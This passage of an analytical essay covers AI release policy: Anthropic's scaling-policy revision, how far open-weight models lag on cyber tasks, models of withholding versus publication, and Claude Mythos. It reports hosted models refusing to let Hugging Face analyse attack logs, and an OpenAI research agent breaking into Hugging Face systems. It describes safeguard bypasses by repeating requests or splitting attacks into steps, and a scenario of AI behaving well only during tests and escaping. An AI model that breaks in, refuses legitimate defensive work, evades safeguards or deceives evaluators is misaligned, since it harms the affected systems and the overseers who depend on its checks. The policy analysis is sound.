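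That later report, from August 2026, also covered both marginal and absolute risk, and Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of its work justified the risks. But when it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. It attributed the change to recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

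The companies' behaviour that summer doesn't suggest a collapse in standards. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model stronger than its public ones, and OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities. It is unclear how much of this was caution. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have held its model back as too dangerous, or might simply have built it for specialised internal work.

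### The argument over pausing alone

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0. The old promise had put Anthropic's reputation at stake, and they thought dropping it made the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have signaled convincingly to governments that the danger was serious. They doubted that a report admitting an unacceptable risk while justifying the release would have the same effect.

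The old footnote had made Anthropic's commitments conditional from the start, but many people believed that the company had bound itself, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Some of those people now trust its newer promises less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and advised readers to treat it as a plan.

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse. If the company best known for such promises calls them unrealistic, a less careful rival can drop its own promise to pause without adding the new reports that Anthropic offers in exchange. Anthropic's policy was meant to encourage a race to the top, but this would bring closer the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

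Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, replied that the company was always able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily have got a different impression. He also thinks that regulation strong enough to solve the problem is unlikely for now. On this view, if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either break it later or pause alone, and by pausing alone it would have lost its influence without stopping anyone else.

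After closer study, Williams and Freund largely agreed. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the written promise and later rely on the footnote, which would give it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it better to be honest about limits than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

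The argument from honesty is persuasive, but it defends the way Anthropic made the change more than the change itself, because a company can be honest about having a low standard. The value of pausing alone depends on the danger and on how close rivals are. If a careless rival will soon release an equivalent model for anyone to download, Anthropic's pause would delay the harm only briefly. But it would prevent any accidents that Anthropic's own model might cause. It could also give defenders time to prepare, and a few months may be valuable if a capability is new.

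Anthropic could also have promised more without falling far behind a competitor. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. The new reports still rely heavily on Anthropic's own judgement, and the policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In April 2026 the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review at other times, but the trust did not request one for the August report.

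Williams and Freund's other recommendation was that Anthropic press harder for rules that bind both it and its rivals. This follows from Anthropic's own reasoning that one company can't solve the problem because its rivals won't cooperate. Anthropic had supported some legislation, but Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its argument required. In June 2026 the company published proposals for regulating advanced AI, in which it argued that making developers publish their safety frameworks and test results was necessary but "not sufficient" (Anthropic, 2026).

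## 2024 to 2026: open-weight models and what withholding delays

One company's restraint achieves least when a rival such as developer D publishes the weights of a comparable model. Nobody can recall the copies, so D's threshold for release becomes the effective threshold for that capability, even if D later regrets the release.

Licences do little to prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that people in China allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. It also warns that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless work, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

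A skilled user can remove an open model's safeguards, but the safeguards still deter people who don't know how or don't want to make the effort. A model's size is another obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models needs only one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

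### Marginal risk

Many open releases add little danger because the capability already exists elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) around this point. They argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, compared with what closed models and older tools such as search engines already make possible. Their framework has six steps:

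1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed how much risk open models add to what existing tools already allow, using two examples. It judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. It judged the added risk of sexual images made of real people without their consent to be considerable, because open image models made such pictures much easier to produce and victims had few defences. For most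 other kinds of misuse, it found existing research too incomplete to establish how much risk open models added.

This seriously challenges the idea that every open release lowers the effective threshold. If a model doesn't help anyone do something they couldn't already do, publishing it doesn't change the threshold, however careless the developer. A critic of D therefore has to show that D's model gives people a new ability, not just that D tested it badly.

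The framework is hard to apply. Zhang notes that people can measure added risk only if they agree on what would have happened without the model, and they often struggle to agree. If the comparison includes earlier open models, each release makes the next look harmless. Company policies that measure risk against rivals have the same problem. Comparisons with closed models can also mislead. A hosted model may be able to write an attack program, but a criminal can't use that capability if the model refuses the request.

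Assessments also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws was reasonable in early 2024, but by 2026 the best models could find flaws and write working attacks largely on their own. The question then was how soon an open model could do the same.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Withholding a capability delays its spread only until somebody publishes a comparable model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each major open model, he counted back from the date its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. He used the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale.

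Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, 71 days after closed models had reached its score. By the same measure, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind on 4 November. It still led the open models on 3 December, when its lag had grown to 93 days. These figures don't show the gap steadily narrowing, since Llama was almost as close to closed models in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 2026.

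Other overall estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into an index, found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch's 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, was 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

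All these lags start from the public release of a closed model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full lag between the first model to reach a score and the first open model to match it may be longer. If a company withholds a model for several months before selling it, the figures don't include those months.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai rated its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8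 scored 61 percent. On a published set of difficult science questions, both scored about 91 percent. Developers can prepare for published tests, deliberately or not, so lags estimated from them may be too short.

### Cyberattacks

For a dangerous capability, the lag on the relevant tasks matters more than the overall lag. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured that lag in two ways. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI first gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6.

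The researchers then asked each model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The simulations also had no defenders.

The table sets these results beside other estimates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

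| Who measured it | What they measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, when the weights came out | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | The best available | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyberattack ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
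| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber ability, as of October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap on cyber tasks seems to have narrowed. Epoch's later figure may be higher only because Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been public for over a month, whereas AISI counted from the day the open model came out. The Decoder reported a similar estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks.

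Models a few months apart on a general scale can still differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models built the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did so for none, although it was only three months behind on Raschka's general scale.

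On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker who can afford to keep trying needs only one success, and open models are often cheap. At advertised prices, one long run on the network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model also completed fewer steps.

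Safeguards gave little protection in these tests. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks as a series of technical steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's researchers got past this by repeating the request. The testers didn't have to modify the models, though a determined attacker could.

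### Biology

There is less evidence about biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. The result is evidence about Z.ai's safeguards, but it is weak evidence about the model's capabilities in biology.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss measured knowledge more directly. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, the company trained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, because an attacker might do the same. As noted earlier, gpt-oss was only slightly behind OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI accepted that publication might add somewhat to what existing open models could do in biology, but judged that it wouldn't advance open models much.

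Zhang reports that the best open and closed models on this test all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Such similar scores may mean that the models are equally useful to an attacker, or only that the questions are too easy to separate them. Either way, a company that withheld its best model would have withheld little of the knowledge in this test.

### Whether the followers have bars of their own

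A follower that catches up doesn't have to release everything it can build. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and six smaller models under a licence that allows almost any use. R1 reasons at length before answering, an approach OpenAI had introduced to the public only in September 2024. Commey argues that R1 took such models out of the control of any one American company. But OpenAI was already selling its own version, so R1 is better evidence of how fast a follower can catch up than of a follower releasing something others thought too dangerous.

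A follower could also remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing material rather than just switch off its refusals, although much of the material for cyberattacks is public. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that publishes open models, is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes this as an open research question.

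The company proposes to widen access in stages, for example by starting with monitored hosting or vetted defenders and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it. At each stage it would choose the most open option it could justify. A model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once organisations have patched their systems. The stages would also have to be quick enough for defenders to learn from a model before it was out of date.

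Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access and trained the models to bring out their most harmful abilities. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The work was careful, but this standard depends on what others have published. If D releases a more dangerous model, the same standard would allow Thinking Machines to release one too. The company does say that staying behind the most dangerous models is "important but not sufficient", and it considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use.

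Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in stages, offering hosted access on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights 11 days later. The British and American institutes published their preliminary results on 23 July, which left four days to act on them. A stage this short lets outsiders learn what is coming, but few organisations could strengthen their defences in that time.

Followers' standards therefore differ widely. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that one company could freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly. They added that Meta had published its latest open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, so outsiders may be unable to check whether a company meets even a written standard.

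### Whom withholding delays

A six-month lag doesn't delay everyone by six months, because some people have other routes to a withheld capability. In Commey's model, which treats attackers and defenders separately, withholding helps to the extent that it delays attackers and does damage to the extent that it delays defenders.

In the model, each group has a rate at which it obtains a substitute by any route, including theft, copying, buying access through intermediaries or waiting for a rival's release. With a rate of *λ* per year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years. In the main example, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait just over a year on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. After a year of withholding, 61 percent of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of defenders.

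Restriction favours the attackers exactly when their rate, *λ*, is higher than the defenders'. Commey discounts the future at a rate *ρ* of 0.35 per year, so earlier years count for more, and each group has the capability for a share *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of this weighted time. The share is 73 percent for the attackers and 67 percent for the defenders. Immediate publication would raise both to 100 percent, so the defenders would gain slightly more.

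The opposite happens if defenders are quicker. With a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would give the capability to the 82 percent of attackers and 22 percent of defenders who would otherwise still lack it after a year. Even when attackers are quicker, they can gain more than defenders if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence.

A higher rate for attackers is not enough to justify publication, because a third group, opportunistic attackers, can't steal or copy a withheld model. Their rate is close to zero, so publication gives them almost all of the model's extra power. If there are many of them, the harm they do can outweigh any benefit to defenders.

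An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can slow defenders. An AI agent broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI later identified the main cause as one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the hosted models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines.

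This is one case, and Hugging Face didn't name the companies whose models refused. It recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having an approved alternative ready for emergencies. Commey suggests that a hosting company could instead identify emergency responders in advance and relax its filters for them, which would help defenders without publishing anything.

### Whether defenders are ready first

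A developer can try to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use a model before everyone else. Early access helps only if they put protections in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate *μ*, attackers obtain a substitute at rate *λ*, and the private period lasts *τ* years, Commey calculates the chance of success as

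*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders would finish before the attackers if the private period never ended. The second is the chance that at least one of the two groups finishes before the period ends. With *μ* = 2.5, defenders need about five months on average. If *λ* is 0.95 and the private period is half a year, the defenders have about a 60 percent chance of finishing first during that period. The attackers have a 23 percent chance, and there is an 18 percent chance that neither group has finished when the developer releases the model to everyone.

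Doubling the private period to a year raises the defenders' chance of success to 70 percent, while doubling their speed instead raises it to 80 percent. Speed matters even more when attackers are quick. With *μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4, the defenders need two years on average and the attackers three months. The defenders then succeed only 11 percent of the time with a one-year private period, and even an unlimited one would barely raise their chance.

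The measured lags suggest attackers may be faster than in the 60 percent case. If they get a substitute after six months on average, which is within the range of the cyber estimates, *λ* is 2 and the defenders' chance over half a year falls to 50 percent. But the formula assumes that a substitute is equally likely to turn up on any day, including the first. If one always arrived exactly six months later, the defenders' chance would be 71 percent. The real pattern is probably in between, because open models tend to follow after a few months but a theft could happen at any time.

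Commey warns against treating the lag between two releases as the time an attacker needs, because some attackers will have a stolen copy before any open model appears, and others will need months to make use of an open model. The formula models a single typical defender and ignores faulty fixes and leaks from the selected organisations.

### Which release policy comes out best

Commey also compares four complete policies. The developer can host the model for approved users only, give defenders early access and then publish the weights, publish immediately with default safeguards, or publish immediately with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms, with a penalty for irreversible losses.

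In the main example, early access for defenders (−1.07) and immediate publication with safeguards (−1.11) nearly tie. Hosting scores −1.46, and publication with minimal restrictions scores −1.96. Safeguards improve the score this much because Commey assumes by default that they prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse while making the model only 13 percent less useful for defence. The best period of early access is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year limit Commey set, and he advises against treating it as a recommendation.

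He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards came first in 44 percent of them, early access in 31 percent, hosting in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages depend on which combinations he chose to include, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Hosting came first in only 8 percent of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions, but in 32 percent with a wider range, almost as often as publication with safeguards.

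As expected, hosting did worse when attackers found substitutes quickly. It won 25 percent of the combinations in the quarter where attackers were slowest and 13 percent in the quarter where they were fastest. Two other factors mattered more. Hosting's share rose from 3 percent in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38 percent in the quarter with the most, and it fell from 32 percent when the assumed benefits of openness were small to 7 percent when they were large.

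In his main example, Commey assigns publication with safeguards more than four times the yearly benefit of hosting, excluding any effect on attacks. He calls his ranking of the policies' benefits his most consequential structural assumption, and he varied the scale of the benefits but never reversed their order. He also represents irreversible loss as a single expected figure. Someone who thinks a published model might help kill millions of people would use a much larger figure and could get the opposite ranking of the policies. Commey's model helps show where people disagree, but developers can't use it to decide what to release without measurements that nobody yet has.

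A developer may not want the policy that is best for society. Keeping a model's weights private and selling access to it protects subscription income, even where it gives defenders no extra time. Publishing the weights can weaken a competitor's product or attract customers, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. Moonshot's openness and Anthropic's caution each fit the company's commercial interests, so a developer's preference is poor evidence about which policy is safer.

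### The first months of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 offered an early test of these arguments. Its cyber score on Epoch's index was 160, close to the 165 of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April 2026. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed.

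A wave of serious software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and difficult period in which the software industry had to change how it worked, and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

The wave of flaws doesn't settle the question. Many became known because defenders were finding and fixing them, which early access and open models should both encourage. Lambert didn't show that attackers had relied on GLM-5.3 or any other open model. GLM-5.3 may also have done less harm than a leak in April would have, because defenders had several months of warning and were already working with closed models. If so, the quiet first month is partly evidence for withholding.

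Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, ran a more direct test. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before every user receives the update, and an attacker who reads the code can work out what was wrong. Lee used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page in an unprotected copy of Firefox could lose files from their computer.

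An attacker would still have to lure people to the page, so the finding doesn't show widespread harm. But it does show that repairing a flaw isn't enough to protect users from an attacker with an open model, because the published repair can help the attacker until the update reaches users.

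## April 2026 onwards: Claude Mythos and other models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. It offered the model to selected organisations instead of the public, to try to give defenders a head start of several months.

### What Anthropic held back

In the weeks before the announcement on 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that software developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos also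 combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

Anthropic had a product to promote, but outside tests supported much of this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

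In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed Anthropic's claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, calling it "just not true". AISI's simulation doesn't settle this, because it measures attacks on a network more than the search for unknown flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. That is evidence for Anthropic's claim, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

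Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release similar models once it had better safeguards.

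Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic stated in the model's system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that the decision did not come from this policy. The catastrophic risks it assessed under the policy did not include hacking, and it rated them as low. Anthropic therefore held itself to a stricter standard than the one it had published, but could have dropped the stricter standard without breaking the policy.

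### Rivals with comparable models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and let software developers build on it from the next day (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

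With only ten attempts each, two models that both had a 45 percent chance of completing the attack would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The second simulation suggests that Mythos was ahead, but GPT-5.5 performed comparably on the first.

OpenAI relied on safeguards to limit how much of this ability the public could use. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to write a working attack on a known flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help. Vetted defenders get the attack code so they can check whether a repair works. From 7 May, a smaller group could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would run the attack against a live target. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

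OpenAI followed its own written rules when it released GPT-5.5. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the company rated the model's hacking ability as High but not Critical, and launched it with tighter controls on high-risk cyber activity. OpenAI's bar for a public launch was still lower than Anthropic's. On 22 May, a month after GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models as capable as Mythos.

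Eighteen days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic explained that it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. The timing is also consistent with competitive pressure from GPT-5.5, but there is no direct evidence that this pressure led Anthropic to lower its standard for release.

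| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos | 42 days before |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and its partners | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards | 16 |
| 7 May | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders | 30 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
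| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order | 66 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 85 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | 111 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, but still restricts Mythos 5.1 | 147 |

If a hosted model with safeguards counts as a substitute, Anthropic's exclusive period lasted 16 days from the announcement, or 58 days from the start of internal use. An attacker who wanted a model without effective safeguards had to wait much longer. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model known to have completed AISI's simulated attack, though only once. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had also begun to solve a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's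 index of cyber ability, was public by early September, about five months after the announcement.

Google's position is less clear. UK AISI and CAISI reported in July that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, but they didn't name the developers. Google, as a partner, had been able to use Mythos since April.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September the less restricted Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access that security teams could apply for. By then it was restricting the model's full hacking ability only by checking who used it, much as OpenAI had done since the spring.

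### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. In an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the hard part was now checking flaws, reporting them and writing fixes fast enough, rather than finding them.

Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as Mythos had rated them. By 22 May Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

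A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, so the 16 days before GPT-5.5 were barely enough to fix one that Anthropic reported on the first day. Software companies normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days to allow time for repairs, but Fable 5 came out on day 63. However, many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than the public dates indicate.

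After nearly five months, few open-source repairs had been recorded. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's public record listed 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings of every severity. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and he couldn't reconcile the two. He also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. His total seems to cover only Anthropic's open-source scan, so it probably leaves out repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products.

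The head start therefore helped, but mostly organisations with enough staff to use it. This fits Commey's calculation that faster repairs can help defenders more than a longer delay. Defenders can also benefit from public models. Anthropic reported that business customers had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, although they were repairing their own code, which is quicker than asking volunteers to do it.

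### The American government steps in

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the American government banned foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure. The company repeated the work with weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and an earlier Kimi model found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same code.

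This argument from marginal risk is fairly good, because Anthropic compared the models on the exact task that had caused the alarm. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

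Anthropic then proposed a common scale for judging such failures. Its four criteria are how many kinds of attack the technique allows, how much effort it takes to use, how easy it is to discover, and how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The last criterion has the same weakness as a competitor clause. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model, attackers gain less by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, so the same failure gets a lower score.

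The US government was concerned that month about OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 as well as Fable 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had already given the government a larger role in AI security. Anthropic promised to let officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

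For 19 days in June, an outside authority held Anthropic to a stricter standard than the company's own. Anthropic wanted such interventions to follow a clear process. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release after independent tests, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. The June controls did not raise the standard for Moonshot, which published Kimi K3's weights less than four weeks after the controls ended.

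### The case against waiting

A developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written when Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about four months, argues that this internal use can make delay harmful. Employees can use the withheld model to build a better one, and then use that to build the next, while everyone else works with older systems. The company gains power over its customers, its competitors and perhaps its government.

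Other people also learn less about what AI can do, so they have less reason to prepare for it. They can't use the model for research, including safety research, or for working out disagreements. According to the essay, sharing a model with selected partners probably doesn't provide most of these benefits. It recommends delaying a public release only if the company also slows its development and internal use of AI.

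The essay's main concern is an AI that secretly pursues its own goals, or those of a few people. If a company lets such a system automate its research, the system can influence its successors' goals. By the time one of them is powerful enough to take over, a safety test before public release may be too late. That AI might behave well only during the test, or escape before it. It might also be so useful that the company's leaders refuse to hold it back. To prevent this, the company would need to intervene before using the earlier system for research.

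This scenario rests on reasoning, not direct evidence, and concerns AI much more powerful than Mythos. The claim about public awareness has more immediate support, since people outside Anthropic and its partners learned what Mythos could do six weeks after the company's staff began using it. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased version of Claude had helped produce the proof, so the public could see the result but couldn't use the model.

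The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to delay release. If Anthropic had released Mythos without adequate safeguards in April, criminals could have used it to exploit thousands of unrepaired flaws. According to the essay, delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its effect is unclear over one to five years and likely harmful after that. The essay also argues that Mythos did not pose much risk of a global catastrophe. Even if that is right, an early release could still have led to many costly break-ins, which companies and hospitals have good reason to avoid.

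The essay even considers permanent delay as a defence against misuse. If companies always kept their best models private and shared them with defenders, defenders would stay ahead of attackers. But this would be expensive, and every leading company would have to cooperate. If one of them released its best model, the public would face a much larger jump in AI ability than if companies had released each model as they built it.

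Public release can also help careless developers build a comparable system sooner, because they can use the model for their own research or train a copy on its answers. According to the essay, this is perhaps the biggest drawback of its position, though its guess is that the benefits are greater.

The release of Fable 5 shows that a developer can find a middle course between full release and secrecy. Anthropic let users see what a model of this class could do in most fields, but kept the strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders. This answers much of the complaint that the public is uninformed, but it doesn't stop a company from using its best models to build their successors.

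### Danger before release

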